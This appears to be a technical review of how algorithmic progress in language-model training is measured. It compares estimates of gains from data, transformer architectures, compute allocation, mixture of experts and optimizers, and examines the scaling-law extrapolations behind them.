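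Josephson writes that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. Multiplying the literature estimates in each class gives between about 340× and 2,700× for the compute-dependent innovations and between 6× and 11× for the others. The 99 percent figure comes from comparing these products as if they were amounts to be added. Comparing their logarithms instead gives a share of about 77 percent, which is still most of the gain if the estimates are right and the gains multiply.

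Josephson concludes that progress will depend heavily on access to large-scale compute. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments.

### The argument that most algorithmic progress is better data

Sanderson and colleagues treated the data as fixed. Gundlach and colleagues likewise define an algorithm to include the architecture, optimiser and training schedule, but not the dataset. One practical reason is that a model trained on textbooks will have a high loss on forum posts, whatever else it can do. Comparing datasets therefore usually means testing the models on other tasks.

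In an August 2025 essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this omission has misled forecasters. They measure how much models improve, subtract what more compute explains, and call the rest algorithmic. He thinks a large part of the rest comes from better training data, which forecasts should treat separately. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 Alibaba model whose architecture and training setup he considers practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He attributes Qwen3's vastly better performance almost entirely to a dataset that is larger and much closer to the skills people test.

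He compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, part of which may reflect practice at the kind of thinking the tests require. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. On this view, benchmark scores rose because developers chose which skills to teach, and Llama 2 may well know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts.

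Spending on training data is consistent with this explanation. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-written training data, each have yearly revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. He acknowledges that he has no detailed evidence and could be missing something. The Qwen3 example also doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because training on a larger dataset uses more compute.

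Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls this the best argument he knows for the importance of data. He finds the point about synthetic data and distillation the strongest, and cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, which DistilBERT was distilled from. He also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so he is not convinced that data can account for all of it.

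*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates how much different improvements contributed to one reduction in training cost. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about 600 times less to train. The post suggests 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimising for the hardware and 8× from data. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses.

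Millidge proposed training an old and a new model design on both old and new data, using the same compute, to see where the gain comes from. He said he would bet it comes from the datasets.

### Yearly recipes crossed with yearly datasets

In September 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published almost exactly that experiment. They took one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a collection of web pages that a trained classifier picked as most likely to improve a model.

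Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the best one, so that a poor balance between parameters and data wouldn't lower any combination's score. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They measured each gain against the 2019 version at equal scores.

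At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0× gain over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, better data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. Millidge would have won his bet, at least for small models and these tests.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Interval (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29× |
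| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45–1.57× |
| Both together | About 15× | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The combined gain in the last row, 1.57× a year, compounds to only 15×, although independent gains of 12.0× and 3.7× should multiply to about 44×. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because a simple sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But that result applies to scores, which don't convert into compute at a constant rate. One possible reason for the smaller combined gain is that very small models score close to chance on multiple-choice questions whatever their recipe or data, which limits how much any combination can reduce the compute requirement. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who multiplies the two separate gains will overstate the total threefold.

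Noise is also a problem, because Patel and Han trained each combination in their full grid of recipes and datasets only once. *DataDecide* (2025), which compares datasets on the same tests, repeated even its largest runs with three random seeds to measure how much results vary by chance. In Patel and Han's study, the NeoX recipe beats GPT-2 at the four smaller budgets but loses at the largest, which they think may be noise in the tests. They also did only limited tuning of the training settings, and they expect the recipe gains to be more uncertain than their intervals indicate.

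How well a dataset scores depends a good deal on the test. Models trained on the Pile, which mixes scientific papers, code, legal opinions and parliamentary records, do much worse on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han are not surprised, because OLMES questions are in ordinary English and much of the Pile is not. A programming test might well reverse the order. Some of the 12× therefore reflects how closely later datasets resemble the test material, which is roughly Millidge's point about the Flynn effect.

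### Why the result falls below 3× a year

A gain of 1.57× a year is far below the usual estimate of 3×. Over six years, the two rates compound to 15× and about 730×. Patel and Han offer several reasons for the gap.

The researchers note that some innovations, such as the changes to normalisation in OLMo 2, may help only in larger runs or with longer texts than those they tested. The tests did not count tokenizer improvements or savings when a model runs, and they left out synthetic data and new data from human experts. They used only one recipe and one dataset per year, which may not have been the best available. Most of the datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

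These reasons don't all explain the gap with the older estimate equally well. Savings when a model runs can't explain it, since Ho and colleagues didn't count them either. Expert and synthetic data may explain some of the gap with recent estimates, but they are less likely to explain the gap with the older one, which ends in 2023 and measures loss on old collections of text. Scale dependence is a more plausible explanation for that gap. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the recalculated interval for the 2024 study starts at 1.5×.

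Patel and Han add that efficiency was perhaps never the main contribution of model research. As runs grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips wait for data from one another. Much of the research has removed such obstacles. An innovation that makes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP possible gives no efficiency gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the obstacle doesn't arise. In a forecast, its effect appears as growth in physical compute.

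### Data gains in larger models

They suspect that the data gain shrinks with scale. A small model has little capacity, so learning from junk text leaves less room for useful material. This matters less for a large model, which has capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large training run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality. Developers worsen this shortage by training their models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, to keep them small and cheap to run.

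Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP would need about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText can supply, with its roughly 9 billion. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 6 trillion, so a developer using only OpenWebText would have to repeat it more than 600 times.

But this also suggests an opposite effect. Later datasets are usually much larger as well as cleaner, and the extra size adds almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP. In a large run, it could help more than the filtering. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales for this reason. Measured against the 2019 dataset, then, the gain from selecting better text may shrink as training compute grows, while the gain from having more text rises. Their experiment can't show which effect is stronger. Selection still has some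 value in larger runs, since *DataComp-LM* reports a model that performs similarly to Llama 3 8B on 53 language tasks with 6.6 times less compute.

### What a data gain changes in a forecast

If better data account for much of the past gain, none of the three assumptions describes that gain very well. The calendar assumption requires improvement to continue at a steady rate, but selecting text from the web draws on a finite stock. Once a developer has found the best tenth of it, a better filter can add only a limited amount. A larger training run doesn't create better data either. It needs more data, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that available compute grows much faster than available data.

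The experiment assumption comes closest, at least for data selection. Developers can test a filter by training models on different selections and comparing them. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do a lot of this. On that view, data progress might speed up greatly once AI systems do the research. But other gains depend on spending rather than experiment compute, because developers have to pay experts to write problems and have to build the practice versions of websites and software in which they now train models to carry out tasks. Millidge thinks it plausible, though he lacks the figures, that developers' spending on data grows about as fast as their spending on compute, 3–4× a year. If so, a gain that followed spending would have looked like a steady trend over calendar time.

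At the small-scale rate of 1.57× a year, five more years would give a further gain of 9.5×. If data stopped improving and recipes continued at 1.24× a year, the gain would be 2.9×. Patel and Han say they have no active reason to expect data progress to stall, but they didn't test whether synthetic data can replace new text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the harsher possibility that AI systems will need millions of worked examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but probably not stop it.

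Millidge moved towards somewhat longer timelines. He argues that if developers have to pay experts to cover each skill, their models still lack the general learning ability that would make this unnecessary. He also sees signs that real algorithmic changes are contributing more than they did between 2022 and 2024, and they might become the main source of progress as the easy gains from data run out.

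Data gains also vary by skill. Training on mathematics problems may help as much as a hundredfold increase in compute on a mathematics test, but not help at all on a test of legal reasoning. A forecast that includes such gains needs to specify a task as well as a reference algorithm.

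## Scaling experiments on LSTMs and transformers

The Chicago team tested its changes at a single model size, so it could not tell whether the gains would grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs at many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. They wanted to explain the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published models. Their tests on a small model accounted for less than 10× of it. They attribute most of the rest to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which they estimate yields a far larger gain in large training runs than in small ones.

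### How the two architectures differ

An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. Learned gates control what it keeps in the memory, what it adds and what it uses for the next prediction. Anything useful from earlier in the text has to fit into this memory and remain there through every later update. A transformer can instead look back at earlier tokens directly through attention, and in training it doesn't have to process them in order.

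A limited memory probably does little harm to a small model, which can't make much use of distant text anyway, but it hurts a larger model more. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* likewise attributes the transformer's better exponent, a 2020 finding, to its use of long contexts.

### What the ablations account for

In an ablation, a researcher removes or reverts one component of a model and measures how much worse the model gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter using about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. They retuned the learning rate for each variant and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached.

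Most of the gains were small. Normalising before each layer's calculation instead of after it gave a 1.87× gain. AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave a 1.67× gain over the simpler SGD. Rotary embeddings gave a 1.44× gain over the original transformer's way of encoding position, less than the 1.7× that the Chicago team had estimated from the literature. A newer activation function gave 1.17×. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 percent difference.

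The gains from individual components also did not multiply. The team built an early-style transformer by reverting four components together. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives the modern version a 3.55× advantage over this one, but the measured gain was 1.33×. For the full step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the multiplied gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. The researchers suggest that reverting one component spoils its fit with the others, which makes the component look more valuable than it was. Similarly, a Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

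The size of this discount is uncertain. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across model sizes, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×, which is much closer to 3.55×. The same comparison gives 5.9× for the full step from the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from the literature for changes they couldn't easily test: 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Together with the 7.9×, that makes about 76×, but the estimate they were trying to explain is 290 times larger. Even 76× may be too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the tokenizer figure comes from a comparison with an unusually bad tokenizer, one built from English text and then used on many languages.

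### Scaling exponents for three designs

The researchers trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on C4, a public collection of filtered web text. They used 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. To set the learning rates, they tried eight values at each of 11 model sizes in short runs, then fitted a curve for how the best value changes with size. They took the lowest losses at each compute budget from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the results.

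| Design | Scaling exponent | Coefficient | Fall in reducible loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 14% |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 19% |

The LSTM's fitted curve has a smaller coefficient than the modern transformer's, so the LSTM would do better with very little compute. The two curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, well below the range of the fit, and the transformer's advantage widens as compute increases beyond that point.

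The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, which Gundlach and colleagues take as evidence that the components added after 2017 are scale-invariant. This is a fair reading for the components as a group, but it is weaker evidence about each one, because a component that improves the exponent could hide another that worsens it. The small remaining difference in exponents also adds up as compute increases. Using the published constants, the modern transformer's advantage over the early one grows from almost none near 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 2× at 10²² FLOP.

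Theorists disagree about whether architecture should affect the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, and that changes to architecture or data alter only the coefficients. One such mechanism is that a transformer's many layers average out each other's errors. Their view fits the similarity between the two transformers, but it has little bearing on a one-layer LSTM. They also predict that reducible loss falls with the one-sixth power of compute, an exponent of 0.167. That is well above 0.093, though they expect their law to hold only for large, well-trained models. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), by contrast, collects several cases in which architecture changes the curve, including one in which it changed the compute exponent of models that predict forces between atoms.

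The team also scaled up transformers trained with SGD and found almost the same exponent as with AdamW. Ramani and Jain's *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), however, found that a more sophisticated optimizer raised the exponent for model size from about 0.12 to 0.31 in a simplified mathematical model of learning. The paper leaves open whether this also happens in large language models.

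### The gain at two budgets

The published constants give the gain at any budget, once one has chosen whose compute to count. Take a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the researchers use as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. Its reducible loss is

86.2 × (1.3 × 10²²)^(−0.093) ≈ 0.76

To reach the same loss, an LSTM would need

(39.7/0.76)^(1/0.067) ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

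so the gain is about 3,600×. Now give the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to the LSTM instead. Its reducible loss is 1.31, which the transformer reaches with 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the gain is about 365×. Both answers are correct for the question they address.

| Whose compute is fixed | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The LSTM's (old method) | 7× | 365× |
| The transformer's (new method) | 15× | 3,600× |

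The constants are rounded, so these figures could be off by 10 or 20 percent. At a loss of 5.3, for instance, the rounded constants give 6.8×, while the paper's figure is 7.9×.

Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of the old method's compute, but their totals for 2023 evidently use the new method's. They report a gain of 1,309× from the LSTM to the early transformer with a good division between parameters and data. The constants give about 1,400× if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's compute, but only about 230× if it is the LSTM's. The totals therefore take the form that effective compute requires. But they depend on the LSTM's curve continuing past 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM the team trained.

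### From Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation

The second scale-dependent gain came from a better split of compute between parameters and training data, without a new architecture. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under their rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, so a tenfold increase in compute means 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which used the same compute but a quarter of the data.

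Kaplan and colleagues experimented on small models and did not count the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. These parameters make up a large share of a small model. Experiments on two-layer transformers in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) support earlier findings that this omission explains much of the disagreement.

To calculate the cost of the mistake, Gundlach and colleagues assume that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is true and that a developer divides compute by the Kaplan rule. The gain from correcting the division is

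M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

Here C is the compute of the developer who follows the Kaplan rule. The sum in brackets is that developer's reducible loss, with one term for too few parameters and one for too little data.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the developer trains a model of 50 billion parameters on only 43 billion tokens, whereas the law favours about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The parameter and data terms are 0.09 and 0.43, so most of the reducible loss comes from the shortage of data, and the compute gain from following the law is 3.7×. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the terms are 0.007 and 0.195, and the gain is about 275×. The gain rises steadily between these budgets. Near 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules do equally well, which helps explain why the mistake went unnoticed for two years.

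If one instead fixes the compute of the developer who divides it well, the gain is about 7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 60,000× at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second figure has little practical meaning, because the other developer would be building a model of more than 10¹⁷ parameters, which nobody would do. Developers got the benefit of the correction when they changed the rule. Counting the later growth of that benefit as progress means comparing every new model with one that nobody would train.

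The formula also depends on a disputed constant, the exponent for data. It uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original value of 0.28, but a later replication that Liu and Gore cite found 0.37. With 0.37 and the other exponents unchanged, the gain at large budgets grows as compute to the power of 0.44 instead of 0.51. The 3.7× figure also depends on developers having followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

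### Accounting for the 22,000×

Gundlach and colleagues use these pieces to reconstruct a total gain of 3,360× over an LSTM by 2023. The first version of their paper gave 6,930×, a figure still in their conference abstract. The shares in the table are logarithmic.

| Source of gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Gain | Share of the 3,360× |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan allocation | 352× | 72% |
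| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |
| Still missing from the 22,000× | 6.5× | – |

The scale-invariant 2.6× is roughly the product of the 1.33× measured for the newer transformer components and the 2× assumed for mixture of experts. The team left out data and tokenizers because it considered those estimates too uncertain. They could fill part of the remaining gap, as could smaller innovations that nobody counted. The gap also addresses an objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the earlier figures accounted for almost the whole estimate even though they left out the innovations that made long texts practical.

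The researchers spread the 3,360× over 2012 to 2023, which gives 2.1× a year. But the 22,000× from Ho and colleagues covers only 2014 to 2023. Over those nine years, 3,360× is about 2.5× a year and 22,000× is about 3×. Both estimates are so uncertain that the similarity between these rates could easily be due to chance.

Scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, but only part of that came from making models larger. The modern transformer already has a 15× gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is a third, in logarithms, of its gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and this third came with the new architecture itself.

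Forethought uses the first version's figures to separate the two effects. With training budgets growing as they actually did, the gain reached 21,400× by 2025, equivalent to efficiency doubling about every 7 months from 2017. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was 155×, a doubling time of about 13 months. Almost all of the 155× comes from the switch to transformers, so progress at that scale would look very slow if measured from just after the switch. In the revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32× expected from a decade of Moore's law.

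### The same models measured against different references

Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts always gives a 2× gain over a dense transformer, one that uses all its parameters for every token. The gain over dense transformers therefore stays the same as the mixture-of-experts models in their series get larger. The same models' gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because the gap between transformers and LSTMs widens with compute. The published exponents give a slightly higher rate of 73 percent a year, since the gain rises with the 0.39 power of the transformer's compute, which grows 4.1× a year, and 4.1^0.39 is about 1.73.

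The choice of reference doesn't change how good the models are. Suppose a developer gives a transformer ten times more compute, which lowers its reducible loss by 19 percent. An LSTM would need 24 times more compute for the same fall. The same improvement therefore counts as 24-fold growth in effective compute when measured in LSTM compute, and tenfold growth when measured in transformer compute.

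A forecaster can measure effective compute relative to either LSTMs or transformers, but has to use the same baseline throughout. Applying the growth rate measured against LSTMs to a scaling law fitted to transformers would count the transformer's better exponent twice, because that law already includes it. The researchers also point out that a developer can keep recording rapid progress against a fixed old algorithm without improving at all on today's methods.

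### How far the extrapolation can stretch

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI about the paper's first version, thinks the experiments lend "quite a bit of weight" to scale dependence. He is much less comfortable with the numbers, which depend on "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" beyond the largest runs. Scale dependence might change with scale, so two curves that diverge at 10¹⁷ FLOP could be parallel at 10²². Hans Gundlach told him the project had little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017.

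The curves fit the measured points closely, and the confidence interval on each exponent is no wider than ±0.001, but a close fit doesn't guarantee accurate predictions at larger scales. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it predicts larger runs left out of the fit, since several laws can match the same points and then diverge. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that tuning and the choice of data matter more than the error of the fit.

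The team tested how much the total gain for 2023 depends on the difference between the two exponents, 0.026, by raising and lowering that difference by 25 percent. If the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays at its measured value, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If the coefficient stays fixed instead, the total ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second range is misleading because changing the slope without adjusting the coefficient moves the curve away from the measured losses.

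The top of the first range is still 74 times the bottom. Over 11 years, that range corresponds to growth of about 1.75× to 2.6× a year, which makes the spread look much smaller. Throughout the range, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the logarithmic gain. Varying the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 had little effect on the total.

### Whether the LSTM got a fair test

Underestimating the LSTM's exponent would inflate the estimated gain at every large budget. The transformer's exponent has independent support from an earlier study, which used the same tokenizer and slightly different data and found values from 0.092 to 0.106. The researchers found very little earlier work on LSTMs to compare with. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, and that developers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well.

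The team tried to test the LSTM fairly. Published recipes from 2017 use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. With so much web text, the LSTM did better without dropout, and removing it lowered a small model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute. The team found and fixed this problem, but could have missed another setting of similar importance.

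The LSTMs also had only one layer and grew wider, while the transformers grew both wider and deeper. The researchers checked whether this mattered by scaling two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a lower exponent. The models also differed in how far back they could learn from, which is harder to dismiss. All the training texts were 128 tokens long, but the LSTMs learned from stretches of 32 tokens at a time, again following the 2017 recipe. If an LSTM needs longer stretches to learn to use its memory, the handicap could grow with model size. But 128-token texts also give a transformer little chance to benefit from long contexts.

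Later LSTMs scale much better. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models of up to 7 billion parameters to compare dense transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that they helped to develop. The xLSTM models reached a lower loss at every budget from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The setup helps xLSTM because Beck and colleagues mostly used texts of 8,192 tokens and counted the compute used by attention, which rises with the square of the text's length. xLSTM also processes tokens in parallel during training and borrows the feedforward layers of transformers.

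This doesn't contradict the MIT result, which deliberately measures progress against an LSTM of the kind available in 2012. But it does mean that the 352× doesn't apply to recurrent networks in general, because part of the gain comes from several years of work on scaling transformers that nobody was then doing for LSTMs.

### What the experiments leave out

All the models were trained on the same dataset, so the study can't show how better data would change either exponent. The change could be considerable, since *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) found that changing the dataset strongly affected the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older ones were within a factor of 3 of one another. Patel and Han later found a 12× gain from data between 2019 and 2025, which is larger than the 6.5× still missing. But they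 measured it with multiple-choice questions, so it can't simply fill a gap in an estimate based on loss.

The experiments also cover only pre-training. Anson Ho points out that the first version's growth rate of 2.23× a year is well below his own estimate of 10×, which includes post-training. He thinks the two numbers measure somewhat different things and can't be cleanly compared. The experiments offer a plausible reason why growth estimates based on published models are several-fold a year, at least for the period when developers moved from LSTMs to transformers and then scaled the transformers up.

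## Whether newer innovations gain or lose value with scale

Developers can switch from LSTMs to transformers only once, so algorithmic progress up to 2030 has to come from newer innovations. Forecasts therefore depend on whether these are worth more or less in larger training runs. The constants published by Gundlach and colleagues imply that ten times more training compute multiplies a transformer's gain over an LSTM by about 2.5. Mixture of experts also gains value with compute, but far more slowly, while the newest optimizers and strict data filters lose value. Reinforcement learning may matter more than any of these, but nobody has published the measurements that would show whether its value rises or falls with scale.

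### How mixture of experts saves compute

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer replaces each feed-forward layer with a set of experts and a small router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends it to the few with the highest scores. The model can store what it learns in all its parameters, but the FLOP it uses on a token depend only on the parameters used to process that token.

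The drawback is that each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. If one expert in 32 is active, the average expert sees about 3 percent of the training text, which may be too little in a short run. This is a reason to expect the gain from mixture-of-experts models to grow with compute. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) found a pattern that fits this in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. In their equations, the part of the loss that comes from limited data is inversely proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.147 for mixture-of-experts models and 0.127 for dense ones, so mixture-of-experts models benefit more from longer training.

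Krajewski and colleagues found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models widened with scale when the amount of training data grew with training compute. In 2022 Clark and colleagues had predicted that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models once both were large enough, but they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so the larger ones were increasingly undertrained.

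### Estimates from 2× to 20×

Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts gives the same 2× gain at every scale. That figure is a rough upper bound from five earlier papers, one of them on image models. Two of the five report less than 2×, one reports more but does not compare models at equal compute, and another has noisy results. This evidence does not show that the gain stays constant as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of increasing the number of experts might be scale-dependent, but their accounting stops in 2023 and does not include them.

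Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, directly measured the gain from using mixture-of-experts models instead of dense ones. They trained more than 300 models, most on budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They first found the best learning rate and batch size for each budget, separately for each type of model. The gain rose as they activated a smaller share of the experts, and for any given share it rose with compute.

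It also depended on granularity, or how finely the developer divides the experts. Splitting each expert in two and sending each token to twice as many experts leaves the compute per token almost unchanged, but gives the router more combinations to choose from. Tian and colleagues found a best range, beyond which finer division made the model worse.

For a model with 3.1 percent of its experts active and close to the best granularity, their fitted law works out to approximately

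G = 7.2 × (C/10²²)^0.10

This gives a gain of 2.9× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 5.1× at 3 × 10²⁰ and 7.2× at 10²². The last budget is about 30 times larger than any in the fit, so Tian and colleagues checked the prediction with one pair of larger models. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, their losses differed by about 0.01, although the dense model had used roughly seven times as much compute. Their average benchmark scores were also close, at 45.5 for the mixture-of-experts model and 44.0 for the dense one, but some individual scores differed widely. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the dense model scored 48.0 and the mixture-of-experts model 35.7.

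Krajewski and colleagues report much larger gains, 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40× above 10²⁵. Both figures are extrapolations, because their largest models had about 85 million active parameters and trained on at most 130 billion tokens, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Recalculating the gain from their rounded constants gives about 16× at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and 19× at 2 × 10²⁰, in line with the reported 20×, but only 28× at 5 × 10²⁵, where they report more than 40×.

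The higher number is also doubtful because its fit puts the irreducible loss at 0.47 and predicts that a mixture-of-experts model would reach a loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both values are below the estimates of irreducible loss on web text collected by Gundlach and colleagues, which range from about 1.7 to 2.0. Different datasets and tokenizers shift these values, but a curve with a floor of 0.47 could easily be wrong at large compute budgets.

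### Why the two scaling studies disagree

At 10²⁰ FLOP, Tian and colleagues' law gives about 4.5×, less than a quarter of Krajewski and colleagues' figure. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's sparser models, its different definition of granularity, and its use of the same training settings across experiments.

Their own law suggests that sparsity explains only a small part of the gap between 4.5× and 20×. Krajewski and colleagues activated one expert in 64, against about one in 32, and making that change in the formula raises the gain only from 4.5× to 5.5×. Granularity can't explain the gap either, because the 4.5× figure already assumes a nearly ideal value. The most likely cause is therefore the training settings. The best learning rate and batch size change with the compute budget and differ between the two kinds of model, so using the same settings for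 both can easily favour one of them. If the settings favoured mixture of experts, part of the 20× gain comes from a badly tuned dense baseline.

The lower estimate looks more reliable because it comes from models tuned for each compute budget and was checked directly near 10²² FLOP. However, it is biased towards current practice, since the team trained its models on more than three times the compute-optimal number of tokens, as developers now often do.

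The studies agree more closely on how fast the gain grows. Ten times more compute multiplies it by about 1.26 according to Tian and colleagues, and by about 1.15 if one takes the 20× and 40× of Krajewski and colleagues at face value. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, the gain from mixture of experts rises by 9 to 15 percent a year without any further invention. The transformer's gain over the LSTM rises by 73 percent a year at the same compute growth. Forethought is right that mixture of experts is probably scale-dependent and worth more than 2×, but most of the value it provides at large budgets it already provides at small ones.

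Even this modest growth may not hold for every design. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. Under those conditions, the gain would be nearly the same at every scale.

A gain of 7× is 3.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues assumed. It makes more sense to count most of the difference as progress after 2023, because the design's developers were still refining it in 2025. If the models of 2023 had already achieved the full gain, it would also account for much of the 6.5× that Gundlach and colleagues could not explain in their total for that year.

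The gain also doesn't translate fully into lower costs. The mixture-of-experts model in the Ant Group comparison has almost three times as many parameters as the dense model, and all of them have to be stored in memory. Tian and colleagues count only theoretical FLOP, which leaves out the time chips spend passing tokens to experts on other chips.

### Optimizers

AdamW, the standard optimizer, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and transform the whole update at once. Their developers and others have claimed that these methods train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW.

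*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) tested ten optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of data. The runs used roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP. The study carefully tuned each optimizer, including AdamW, and compared the models only at the end of training. Some earlier comparisons stopped partway through, which can mislead because two optimizers may change rank as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run.

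With a well-tuned baseline, the matrix-based optimizers were still the fastest, but their speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4× in the smallest models to 1.1× in the largest. If it kept falling at a similar rate, it would disappear long before 10²⁵ FLOP. Four model sizes are too few to tell whether it would disappear or level off at a few percent. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) covers a similar group of methods, but its largest model, at 720 million parameters, is too small to tell which will happen.

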